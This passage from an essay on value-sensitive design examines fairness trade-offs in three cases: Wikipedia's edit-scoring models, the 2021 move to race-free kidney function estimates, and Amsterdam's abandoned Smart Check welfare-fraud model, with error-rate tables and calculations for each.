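Smith and colleagues also wanted tools that would show stakeholders how models differ, and some of the same researchers had already tested one. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) used data on criminal defendants instead of Wikipedia edits. The researchers generated a set of models along the frontier between errors and racial disparity, as in the COMPAS example, and built a display with controls for moving between them. One version showed each defendant as a dot, and the other described the results in words.

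They tested the display on 286 online workers. People who answered without it got 37% of the questions about trade-offs right, compared with 56% for people who saw the dots and 66% for those who saw the text, although the quiz had only two such questions.

People who understood the options still disagreed. About 22% chose the model with the smallest disparity, 17% chose the one with the fewest errors, and the rest chose something in between. Yu and colleagues suggest using a voting rule to combine such choices, which would have the same problems as surveys that rank values.

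I would also be cautious about what the participants thought they were choosing.

The model with the smallest disparity, which 22% of people preferred, made 1,651 errors, compared with 1,253 for the most accurate one. If those counts are out of the study's 3,000 defendants, the first model was wrong 55% of the time, more often than random guessing would be.

Despite the paper's title, no designers took part, but the researchers interviewed six criminal justice experts, who found the display useful. One said it could make a trade-off clear but "cannot help with the normative questions".

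### The models that replaced ORES

*Help migrate WikiLoop*, a task on Wikimedia's public work tracker, Phabricator, describes the replacement of ORES. A newer service, Lift Wing, hosts the models, and a family of models called Revert Risk replaces the damage and good-faith models. Wikimedia offered Revert Risk to developers as a more precise alternative.

The change from ORES to Revert Risk also replaced the training label. For ORES, volunteers had judged edits without seeing who made them. According to *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development* (Lo and Walton, 2024), Revert Risk predicts whether someone will revert an edit. If patrollers are too quick to revert newcomers, the model can learn to do the same, and its mistakes will count as correct predictions. COMPAS has the same weakness, because its data record arrests instead of crimes. On Wikipedia the problem can also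 reinforce itself, since *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* shows that flagging an edit makes a revert more likely.

Researchers building the newer models took fairness to newcomers seriously. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) lists bias against new and unregistered editors among ORES's drawbacks and credits Smith and colleagues as an inspiration. According to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), the 2023 paper showed that analyzing an edit's changes more closely can make a model both more accurate and fairer to anonymous editors.

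*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* presents a similar model for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, and uses two fairness measures. One is the ratio between groups in how often they get the favorable result. The other is the gap between groups in how well the model ranks bad edits above good ones. Neither measures the false positive rate for newcomers, which is the chance that the model flags a good edit of theirs. That rate depends on the threshold for flagging edits.

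Wikimedia's engineers did use false positive rates in 2025, when they prepared Revert Risk for Wikipedias that had never had the ORES models. For each language, they chose the threshold at which the model would flag about 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives the results, and the figures below are calculated from the engineers' counts.

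| Wikipedia | Threshold | Share of edits reverted | False positive rate | Share of reverted edits flagged | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.56 | 4.0% | 15.0% | 80% | 82% |
| Lithuanian | 0.35 | 4.5% | 15.0% | 97% | 77% |
| Hindi | 0.88 | 12.7% | 15.0% | 57% | 64% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 7.6% | 15.0% | 30% | 86% |
| Urdu | 0.26 | 0.2% | 15.5% | 80% | 99% |

Making one rate equal left the others far apart, as it would have with COMPAS. A Malay patroller who relied on the filter would miss most of the edits that people end up reverting, while an Urdu patroller would have to check about 100 flagged edits to find one that people end up reverting.

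The table treats languages equally, but it doesn't show how the model treats newcomers. Suppose newcomers make 10% of the good edits on some Wikipedia, and the model flags 60% of those edits and 10% of the other good edits. The overall rate would still be 15%. The engineers' data included each editor's edit count, so they could have checked for such a gap, but the results they posted for each language give a single rate for all editors.

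### Who set the thresholds

The foundation also built Automoderator, which uses Revert Risk to revert the worst edits without waiting for a person. Communities have much more control over this tool. Lo and Walton explain that each Wikipedia has to ask for it, and that its administrators can configure it or switch it off. Before launch, any editor could use a spreadsheet to compare their own judgments with Automoderator's. The planned settings on Wikimedia Phabricator included a caution level, a threshold administrators could adjust directly, and a mode that only logs what the tool would have done.

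On Wikimedia Phabricator, staff estimated Automoderator's false positive rate at about 1% by counting how often somebody else undoes a bot's reverts. In the terms used here, that is a false discovery rate, so it can't be compared with the 15% above. It is also probably too low, because a wrongful revert counts as correct if the newcomer leaves and nobody else notices the mistake.

The history of these models therefore gives a mixed answer to the question of who decides.

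| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Leaving past warnings out of ORES | Halfaker |
| Default filters for ORES scores on the list of recent changes | Wikimedia's designers and engineers |
| Which of those filters to use | Each patroller |
| The 15% target for Revert Risk filters | Wikimedia's engineers |
| Automoderator's threshold | Administrators of each Wikipedia |

For the default filters, Halfaker's team discussed patrollers' needs with the designers, who then decided what the thresholds had to achieve. Patrollers informed that decision, and with Automoderator some stakeholders chose the threshold themselves, but these were experienced editors, who mostly benefit when the model catches more vandalism. Newcomers, who bear the false positives, made none of the choices in the table.

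More consultation might not fix this. Lo and Walton acknowledge that the people who answer requests for feedback are self-selected, and they expect users with technical and economic advantages to take part more. Editors can also use *ORES-Inspect* (2024) to judge whether ORES's predictions were right, but people who quit after one bad experience won't use it.

A community could still protect absent newcomers by setting a limit on their false positive rate and showing administrators that rate whenever they adjust a threshold. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia has kept Revert Risk's predictions since October 2025, which provides much of the data for such a check. Someone would also have to review a sample of newcomers' edits without seeing who made them, as the volunteers did for ORES, because reverts alone don't show which of them were wrong.

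## Kidney function estimates without race

Wikipedia's newer models learn from reverts, so a prediction can match its label and still be wrong. Researchers can check estimates of kidney function more reliably, by comparing them with direct measurements. For almost two decades, American laboratories reported two estimates from the same blood test, a higher one for Black patients and a lower one for everyone else. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula that leaves race out. Researchers measured how the change affected accuracy for Black and non-Black patients separately. The task force didn't name value-sensitive design as its method, so the method can only be applied to its work in hindsight.

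### From a blood test to an estimate

The filtration rate is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in milliliters, scaled to a standard body size. A rate that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. Staff can measure the rate directly by infusing a chemical into the blood and tracking how fast it leaves in the urine, but this is too slow for routine care. Doctors instead estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Weak kidneys raise that level, but so does having a lot of muscle, so formulas adjust for age and sex to account for differences in muscle.

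The standard formula from 2009 also adjusted for race. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, it was

estimate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black

For a man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.6, the first three terms give 141 × 0.187 × 0.700 = 18.5. If he is Black, the last term raises the estimate to 21.4.

Researchers added that term because, in their studies, Black participants had more creatinine on average than white participants with the same measured filtration, for reasons nobody fully understands. The first widely used version, from 1999, raised Black patients' estimates by 21.2%. It was based on 1,628 patients, 187 of them Black. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, study staff assigned each patient's race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin color. Researchers at the time still saw the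 change as an advance, because an earlier formula was based on 249 white men.

The adjustment mattered most near the thresholds that decide treatment. American patients can start building up waiting time for a donated kidney when their estimate falls to 20, or when they start dialysis. The man in the example would qualify with his unadjusted estimate of 18.5 but not with his adjusted estimate of 21.4. Under the adjustment, a Black patient had to wait until the unadjusted estimate fell to 17.3, which takes about 16 months longer for someone losing two points a year. The adjustment also kept Black patients with unadjusted estimates between 52 and 60 above the threshold for kidney disease. A commentary in PracticeUpdate cites a projection that removing the adjustment would make 14,000 more Black patients eligible for a transplant and 60,000 more eligible for referral to a specialist.

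Whether these delays were unfair depends partly on whether the adjustment was right. If Black patients' kidneys filter better than their creatinine levels suggest, the man with an estimate of 21.4 had better kidney function than a white man with the same creatinine level, and the formula correctly gave them different estimates.

### The task force

Some hospitals acted before any national advice. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the adjustment in 2017. A San Francisco hospital kept both numbers but relabeled them "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass" after a small group of faculty and trainees lobbied the laboratory for the change (Titus 2021, in the pathologists' magazine *CAP Today*). Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine, thought the new labels stereotyped people even more. He became co-chair of the task force, which the two societies announced in July 2020.

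The task force had 14 members, including two patients whom the co-chairs had asked the societies to appoint. Over ten months it heard from 97 experts and about 450 other people, with separate forums for students, for professionals, and for patients, families and the public. Curtis Warfield, one of the patient members, told Healio (2021) that he and his colleague were asked "how it felt to have the two different calculations", a question that no measure of accuracy could answer.

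The interim report of the National Kidney Foundation and American Society of Nephrology task force, *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2021), lists 30 statements its members agreed on and labels their claims as evidence or value. For example, it labels as evidence the claim that Black Americans have higher creatinine at the same measured filtration rate, and as value the claim that a formula should not be more biased or less accurate for one race, sex or age group. Task force members also told each other their initial leanings. Value-sensitive design asks designers to make much the same separation between facts, stakeholders' values and their own opinions.

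The members listed 26 ways to estimate filtration and cut them to five by consensus. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* gives their six criteria:

- whether laboratories could get a standardized test
- how easily they could adopt the formula
- how diverse the people in the underlying data were
- how close the estimates came to measured filtration
- the consequences for care, public health tracking and research
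- how well the approach served patients

The diversity criterion strongly influenced the choice, because researchers had developed seven of the 12 race-free options on data that included no Black people. But the criteria had no weights, and the members chose by judging strengths and weaknesses together. Another panel could have used the same criteria and chosen differently.

In September 2021 the task force told laboratories to switch immediately to a new creatinine formula that does not use race. It also called for much wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, especially to confirm results for people who have kidney disease or are at risk of it. Four of the formula's developers, including Powe, sat on the task force and so were judging their own work, though they disclosed this.

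### How removing race moved the error

In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) tested the formulas on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, whose filtration researchers had measured directly. They removed race in two ways. One was to delete the race adjustment and leave the rest of the old formula unchanged, as some hospitals had done. The other was to refit the formula by repeating the original statistical analysis without race, so that every number in it could change.

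The table gives the median error in milliliters per minute, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate, and the share that put a patient in the correct stage of kidney function.

| Creatinine formula | Patients | Median error | Within 30% | Correct stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With race (2009) | Black | 3.7 too high | 85.1% | 63.2% |
| | Non-Black | 0.5 too high | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| Race adjustment deleted | Black | 7.1 too low | 86.4% | 59.2% |
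| | Non-Black | 0.5 too high | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| Refitted without race | Black | 3.6 too low | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| | Non-Black | 3.9 too high | 86.5% | 66.7% |

Deleting the adjustment left non-Black patients' estimates unchanged and nearly doubled the size of the median error for Black patients. Refitting the equation without race gave Black patients a median error about as large as with the adjustment, but in the opposite direction. For non-Black patients, the median error rose from almost zero to 3.9.

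Refitting didn't narrow the gap between the groups' median errors, which was 7.6 under both race-free formulas, compared with 3.2 under the old one. A formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex has to give the same estimate to any two people who match on all three. If Black people have more creatinine at the same filtration rate, their estimates will be too low relative to everyone else's, and refitting can only shift both groups' errors up or down together.

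Inker and colleagues varied the weight of Black participants in the data behind the formula from 0 to 100%. The error in each group changed, but the difference between the groups didn't. The recommended formula used a weight of 31.5% because that was the Black share of the studies available, so the makeup of some old datasets largely determined how the error was split between the groups.

Overall accuracy fell slightly. With the groups weighted by their size in the test, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value fell from 88.9% with race to 86.6% after refitting without it, and the share in the correct stage fell from 67.7% to 66.0%.

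Whether the refitted formula is fairer depends on the measure. The old formula had a smaller gap in median error between Black and non-Black patients. The refitted one had a much smaller gap in the share of estimates within 30% of measured kidney function, 0.7 percentage points instead of 4.4, but mostly because estimates for non-Black patients got worse. The share for Black patients rose from 85.1% to 87.2%, an improvement too small to be certain about with 579 people. Neither gap captures the original objection, which was that the formula used a patient's race at all.

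### A second marker

Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter out of the blood, and the standard formula for estimating kidney function from it never needed a race adjustment. Inker and colleagues tested cystatin C alone and together with creatinine.

| Formula | Patients | Median error | Within 30% | Correct stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cystatin C alone, no race | Black | 0.1 too high | 84.6% | 62.5% |
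| | Non-Black | 0.7 too low | 88.9% | 66.1% |
| Both markers, with race | Black | 2.5 too high | 88.6% | 67.9% |
| | Non-Black | 0.6 too high | 92.4% | 70.8% |
| Both markers, refitted without race | Black | 0.1 too low | 90.5% | 68.4% |
| | Non-Black | 2.9 too high | 90.8% | 70.2% |

The race-free formula that uses both creatinine and cystatin C put more patients of each group within 30% of their measured kidney function and in the correct stage than the old creatinine formula had done with race. The difference in median error between Black and non-Black patients was 3.0 ml/min/1.73 m², about the same as the old formula's 3.2. Each marker has its own sources of error, so combining them probably cancels some of the error. Van de Poel would call this innovation, since the second marker gave designers an option they didn't have with creatinine alone. Some tension remains, because the median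 estimate for non-Black patients is 2.9 too high.

Cystatin C, the second marker, also costs more to test than creatinine. In 2020 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid $5.12 for a creatinine test and $18.52 for a cystatin C test. American laboratories run over 250 million creatinine tests a year, so adding cystatin C to all of them at that price would cost about $4.6 billion. Titus reports that only about 2% of laboratories ran cystatin C tests in-house in 2021.

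As a compromise, the task force recommended creatinine for everyone and cystatin C as a follow-up. This directs spending to the cases where a wrong estimate does the most harm. But a patient gets the better estimate only if a doctor orders the follow-up test and a laboratory can run it, so part of the fairness problem moves from the formula to access to testing.

### Who gains and who loses

The same error can help one patient and harm another.

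| Patient | If the estimate is too low | If the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant candidate | Starts building up waiting time early | Starts late |
| Person taking a drug dosed by kidney function | May lose the drug or get too little | May get a harmful dose |
| Would-be kidney donor | May be turned away despite healthy kidneys | May be accepted despite weaker ones |
| Person without a diagnosis | May be told they have a disease they don't have | May miss early treatment |

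The old formula tended to overestimate kidney function in Black patients, and both race-free creatinine formulas tend to underestimate it. Deleting the race adjustment helps Black transplant candidates most, but it is the worst option for Black patients who need a full dose of chemotherapy or want to give a kidney to a relative. Refitting the formula raises the estimates for non-Black patients. A non-Black man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.5 had an estimate of 19.1 under the old formula and has one of 20.4 under the refitted one, so he would have to wait longer to qualify for the transplant waiting list.

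The test data are weakest for the people with the most at stake. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured rate below 30, so the median errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of estimates near the transplant threshold of 20. Inker and colleagues also studied only outpatients without serious additional illnesses. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes that cancer patients were typically missing from such data, although doctors use these estimates for chemotherapy.

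Value-sensitive design would have pushed the task force to ask people in each row of the table which mistake they feared more. The task force did ask patients how they felt about the old formula and invited comments on safety and equity. But its interim report still listed drug dosing, transplant listing and donation among the effects that needed study, and Powe told Titus that many of the task force's later projections came from simulations.

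### The case for keeping race

Critics mainly argue that a formula without race will misjudge Black patients' kidney function in a predictable direction. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 1,248 adults with kidney disease. According to *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, they found that creatinine formulas without race were more biased and less accurate, even after they allowed for other things that affect creatinine. Powe himself had warned in 2020 that removing race could affect Black patients' drug doses, chances of donating a kidney and inclusion in research studies.

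Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old formula already gave Black and non-Black patients the same treatment recommendations at the same measured filtration. He adds that the new formula is projected to remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults.

Inker and colleagues' data only partly support Williams's first claim. The old formula overestimated filtration by 3.2 mL/min/1.73 m² more in Black patients than in other patients, and that difference remained when the team corrected for differences in how the studies measured filtration. So the old formula didn't treat the two groups quite equally. But the refitted formula has a larger difference in the other direction, so this inequality is a poor argument for the refitted formula.

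Defenders also say that most errors are within the 30% margin that doctors usually accept. That is true of individual estimates, but a small error in the same direction for everyone still moves many people across a threshold.

A better reply is that the old formula applied one average to everyone recorded as Black, whatever their ancestry or build, and had no sensible answer for a patient with one Black parent. This is a strong reason not to treat race as a biological fact about an individual. But it doesn't show that the new estimate is closer to the truth for the average Black patient, and on the creatinine figures it is about as far off as the old one.

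The most convincing reply to the critics is to use cystatin C, which both Inker's and Hsu's teams favored. Most of the critics' objections no longer apply when a doctor can measure both cystatin C and creatinine before an important decision. If only creatinine is available, the critics have a point about drugs and donation, and the defenders have one about transplants.

### Giving back the waiting time

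The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, banned race-based formulas for listing patients from July 2022. The ban did not help people whom the old formula had already delayed, so from January 2023 the network required hospitals to search their records for Black candidates whose estimate had been above 20 with the race adjustment and 20 or below without it. Hospitals had a year to do this and had to backdate those candidates' waiting time.

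By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, according to HealthDay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a median gain of 1.7 years, which is substantial when the usual wait is three to five years.

In March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the policy's effect on 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where some of the researchers work, says the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The study compared transplant rates before and after the policy took effect, so other changes in the same period may account for part of the rise.

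Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving some candidates up the list should move others down. Non-Black candidates in the study outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one, so any loss would be spread across more people than the gain.

The correction also depended on old laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant center. Only 109 got waiting time back, with gains ranging from one month to 21 years. Another 104 had no laboratory records from the right period, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died. Patients whose records came mainly from dialysis were less likely to get time back, perhaps because they had seen a specialist late. Hospitals still have to check newly registered candidates, but the policy can't help patients whom no doctor has referred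 for a transplant.

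## Amsterdam's Smart Check for welfare applications

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The model learned from city employees' past judgments, so the city had no standard for checking it as firm as the measured filtration that researchers could use to check the kidney formulas. The city tested the model for bias, tried to remove the bias it found, and abandoned the model when bias appeared again in real use. Long before that, a council that included welfare recipients had told the city to stop. Amsterdam didn't use value-sensitive design, so the method can only be applied to the project in hindsight.

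Outsiders know a lot about Smart Check because the city let journalists examine it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organization, describes the process in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse sent its own tests to city officials, who ran them on the real records and returned totals. This required some trust, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results, although the differences didn't change the main findings.

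### What the city built

In a recent scandal in which an algorithm played a major role, Dutch officials had falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city's internal documents show that it aimed to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform its caseworkers.

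When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker normally decided whether the application looked wrong enough to pass to an investigator. Smart Check took over this first screening. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and an employee from another department made the final decision. The model therefore didn't reject applications, but it helped decide who was investigated.

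Smart Check used 15 features, including information about an applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some features might be correlated with these. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so an employee can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

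The city trained the model on past investigations. Officials had labeled more than half of them "investigation worthy", though in ordinary practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label differently. A prediction therefore counted as correct if it matched an official's judgment, whether or not the applicant had done anything wrong.

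### Who the first model treated worse

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The remaining rows below are calculated from them.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
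| Base rate (calculated) | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| False negative rate (calculated) | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| Accuracy (calculated) | 60.2% | 58.0% |

As with the lender, the false positive share equals the false positive rate times one minus the base rate. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 / 25.86 is 53.0%, so 53.0% did not deserve investigation and the base rate is 47.0%. The model flagged 34.58% of the group, including 13.70% of the group wrongly, so it correctly flagged 20.9%. It also correctly passed 53.0% − 13.7%, or 39.3%, which brings its accuracy to 60.2%. The same steps give an accuracy of 58.0% for non-Dutch applicants.

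Those are poor results. Flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have been right 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the model. For Dutch applicants, the model did beat flagging nobody, which would have been right 53.0% of the time.

Lighthouse Reports doesn't name the data set behind these figures. Base rates near one half suggest that they come from the city's training and test data, since ordinary practice flagged so few people. But the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants is 1.29 times the share for Dutch applicants, which matches the 30% difference the city found in a separate test on newer applications. Either way, the accuracy figures are a bad guide to how the model would perform on everyone who applies for welfare.

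Which group the model treated worse depends on the measure. Flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have been flagged wrongly, so the model treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate. It treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three published measures. Among all applicants, non-Dutch applicants were 1.29 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged and 1.53 times as likely to be flagged at all. Among applicants who did not deserve investigation, they were 1.70 times as likely to be flagged.

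### Choosing a measure by the harm it tracks

Amsterdam decided to equalize the false positive share because an investigation harms people who have done nothing wrong, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate had more to do with the efficiency of the model's predictions than with their effect on vulnerable people.

Amsterdam's investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis on Rotterdam, quotes a benefit recipient who told a municipal committee there that employees came to people's homes in threes and searched the kitchen, the bedroom and even the laundry basket. A flag that can lead to such checks is punitive in Rodolfa and colleagues' sense, so it was right to concentrate on false positives.

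The city still had to choose between the false positive share and the false positive rate, and it chose the false positive share. Like a borrower who knows she would repay, an applicant who has filled in every form correctly will care most about the false positive rate.

If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to the Dutch level of 13.70%, the model would have passed the city's test. But only 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants did not deserve investigation, so the false positive rate among them would have been 13.70 / 40.3, or 34.0%, compared with 25.9% for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants who did not deserve investigation would still have been nearly a third more likely to face one than their Dutch counterparts.

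In ordinary practice the difference would almost disappear. If 6% of Dutch and 8% of non-Dutch applications deserved investigation, 94% and 92% would not, so two groups with equal false positive shares would have false positive rates within about 2% of each other. The city's measure was therefore reasonable for live use, but lenient for judging the model on data in which half the cases were suspect.

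The false positive share is also easier to calculate. A city only has to investigate the people it flagged, count the mistakes and divide by the size of the group. The false positive rate also depends on how many of the people it didn't flag deserved investigation, and the city can only find that out by investigating some of them.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Employees reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women.

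The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' bias ran opposite to the model's. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to an account by MIT Technology Review and its partners that the Pulitzer Center republished. This makes the source of the model's bias harder to identify. If caseworkers had been harsher on migrants, the model could have learned its bias from them.

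To correct the model, the city gave some training cases more influence than others. Among cases labeled investigation worthy, it raised the weight of applicants with a Western nationality and lowered the weight of those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse.

For example, suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and officials labeled 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants as investigation worthy.

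| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as investigation worthy, so nationality no longer predicts the label. A feature that helped the model only as a stand-in for nationality, such as a type of housing, is no longer useful. But the weights affect only what the model learns, and they don't guarantee equal error rates among future applicants.

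On the old applications, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

The city did not try to correct any other bias, and men remained as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and that the gap widened after the reweighting. The city hadn't checked for this because its bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children.

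The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem by comparing it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. As with COMPAS, groups with different base rates can't be equal on every measure, but flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed three of the four published gaps and widened only the one in false discovery rates.

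Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences whom the city had asked for advice, objected that treating migrants equally as a group did not guarantee equal treatment for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postal codes. Unequal treatment of such subgroups would be very hard to detect. Lighthouse Reports' tests covered gender, four age bands, nationality and parenthood. If nationality is divided into Dutch, other Western and non-Western, and parenthood into full-time, part-time and none, there are 72 combinations. The pilot that followed processed nearly 1,600 applications, an average of about 22 per combination, which is far too few to measure an error rate for each.

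### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model to flag real applications for investigation. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Caseworkers had tended to wrongly flag the same groups.

The model also failed on its main purpose. The number of investigations rose, and each was barely more likely to find a real problem than under the caseworkers. The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account, reporting that the model seemed to outperform the old method and made fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing on performance because the organization published the counts behind it. Its journalists also note that the model replaced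 caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. The model learned from data in which about half the cases were investigation worthy. If its scores were accurate for such data, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Suppose that only 7% of real applications deserved investigation. The odds must then be multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93, which brings them down to about 0.096 to 1:

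chance that the flag is right = 0.096 / 1.096 = 9%

An application that just crossed the city's threshold would have had about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The threshold would have needed to be about 0.93 for that chance to be 50%.

With the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants, a model screening 1,000 applications, 70 of them investigation worthy, would correctly flag about 31 and wrongly flag about 240. Caseworkers flagged about 70 in total. The pilot used a different model, so its results surely differed, but a low threshold would also have raised the number of flags.

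Raising the threshold would have been easy, as Lighthouse Reports says, and would have reduced wrong flags for everyone. But the threshold doesn't explain why Dutch applicants and women now received more than their share of them. The reweighting might have overcorrected, or the people who applied in 2023 might have differed from those in the training data. The employees who decided whether each flag was justified may also have judged some groups differently.

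Chance may have played a part too. As an invented example, suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 men, a 22% difference would mean about 98 women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. If it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, also a 22% difference, chance alone would produce the gap only about one time in 200. The evidence for a 22% difference can therefore be weak or strong, depending on how many people were wrongly flagged.

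The project team wanted to keep testing for about another year. Paul de Koning, its manager, conceded that the city could not definitely say that the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. Amsterdam had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

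The caseworkers then took over again, with the biases the city had measured in them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept and described it as "a bit like no decision". The city had held the model to a standard it didn't apply to its staff. It has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### The council that said no

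Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 citizens and interest-group representatives, advised the city on welfare and work. In late 2021, the Smart Check team presented the project to the council, explaining the model's purpose, its data and the analysis of its bias. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to end the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The pilot began more than a year later.

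The council argued that treating someone's year of birth as a sign of possible wrongdoing was discriminatory, and that processing everyone's personal data to find fraud was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough openness or democratic control.

In response, the city removed age and some other variables from the model, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and then went ahead. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved, and thought its members were too afraid of another scandal.

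This response dealt well with the complaint about age but barely addressed the one about proportionality. Using fewer variables reduces the intrusion on each person, but the city would still score every applicant.

In some respects, Amsterdam did more than value-sensitive design asks of a typical project. Welfare applicants are indirect stakeholders because they never see the score, and the team consulted their representatives before finishing the model. Kersing cites research on other Dutch cities that neither told benefit recipients about such projects nor invited them to take part. Elected politicians had less say. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said councilors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

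The Participation Council no longer exists. Amsterdam withdrew the council's founding rules in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Until a new system was ready, the city would consult organizations that represent benefit recipients, with no bylaw governing the arrangement.

### What other benefit recipients think

Fifteen people are too few to show how recipients in general would feel about a model like Smart Check. The best evidence comes from *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), which surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI programs that decide welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more people.

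| Survey | People | Claimants | Choice | Extra wrong rejections that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 987 | 20% | AI or public servant, 36 combinations of speed and error | 2.4 points for each week saved |
| UK, September 2022 | 1,462 | 48% | AI or public servant, 20 combinations | 5 points for each week saved |
| US, December 2024 | 800 | 50% | One of two AI programs, 30 pairs | 0.2 points for each 1% of waiting time saved |

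In each survey, about half the participants answered for themselves, and the last column is based on their answers. The others had to guess how people in the opposite position would answer.

British and American participants both accepted a loss of about 0.2 points of accuracy for each 1% cut in the wait, the same as in the third survey. The British accepted about twice as much loss per week saved, but a week was 25% of the usual four-week wait in their survey and 12.5% of the usual eight-week wait in the American one. The consistency across the three surveys is impressive, though the trade-offs were hypothetical.

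Claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), their answers averaged 5.9 points lower in the first American survey and 5.7 points lower in the British one. The difference was consistent but not large, so the study gives only limited support to the Participation Council's outright refusal. Participants in Britain leaned slightly toward public servants (45.4) when the AI was no faster and no less accurate.

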